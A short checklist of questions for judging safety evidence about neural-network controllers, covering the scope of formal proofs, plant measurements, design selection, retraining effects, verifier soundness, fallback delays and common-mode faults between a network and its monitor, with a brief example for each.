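- Which starting states and what length of time does the proof cover? The ARCH-COMP cart-pole proof covers only a small part of the original starting set.
- Who measured the plant, and under what conditions? A 5% slope is enough to break the cruise controller's contract.
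- How many designs did the engineers test before this one? The more designs they tried, the more likely it is that one passed by luck.
- Has anyone changed the controller since collecting the evidence? Extra training images of the runway crossing made TaxiNet worse overall.
- What confirms the verifier's answer? Verifiers have reported false proofs, as Marabou did in 2023.
- How long can it take from a dangerous command until the fallback acts? In the braking example, a delay of 0.1 s that the engineer overlooked caused a collision.
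- Which single fault could mislead both the network and its monitor? A shared distance sensor made accidents 100 times as frequent in the example above.
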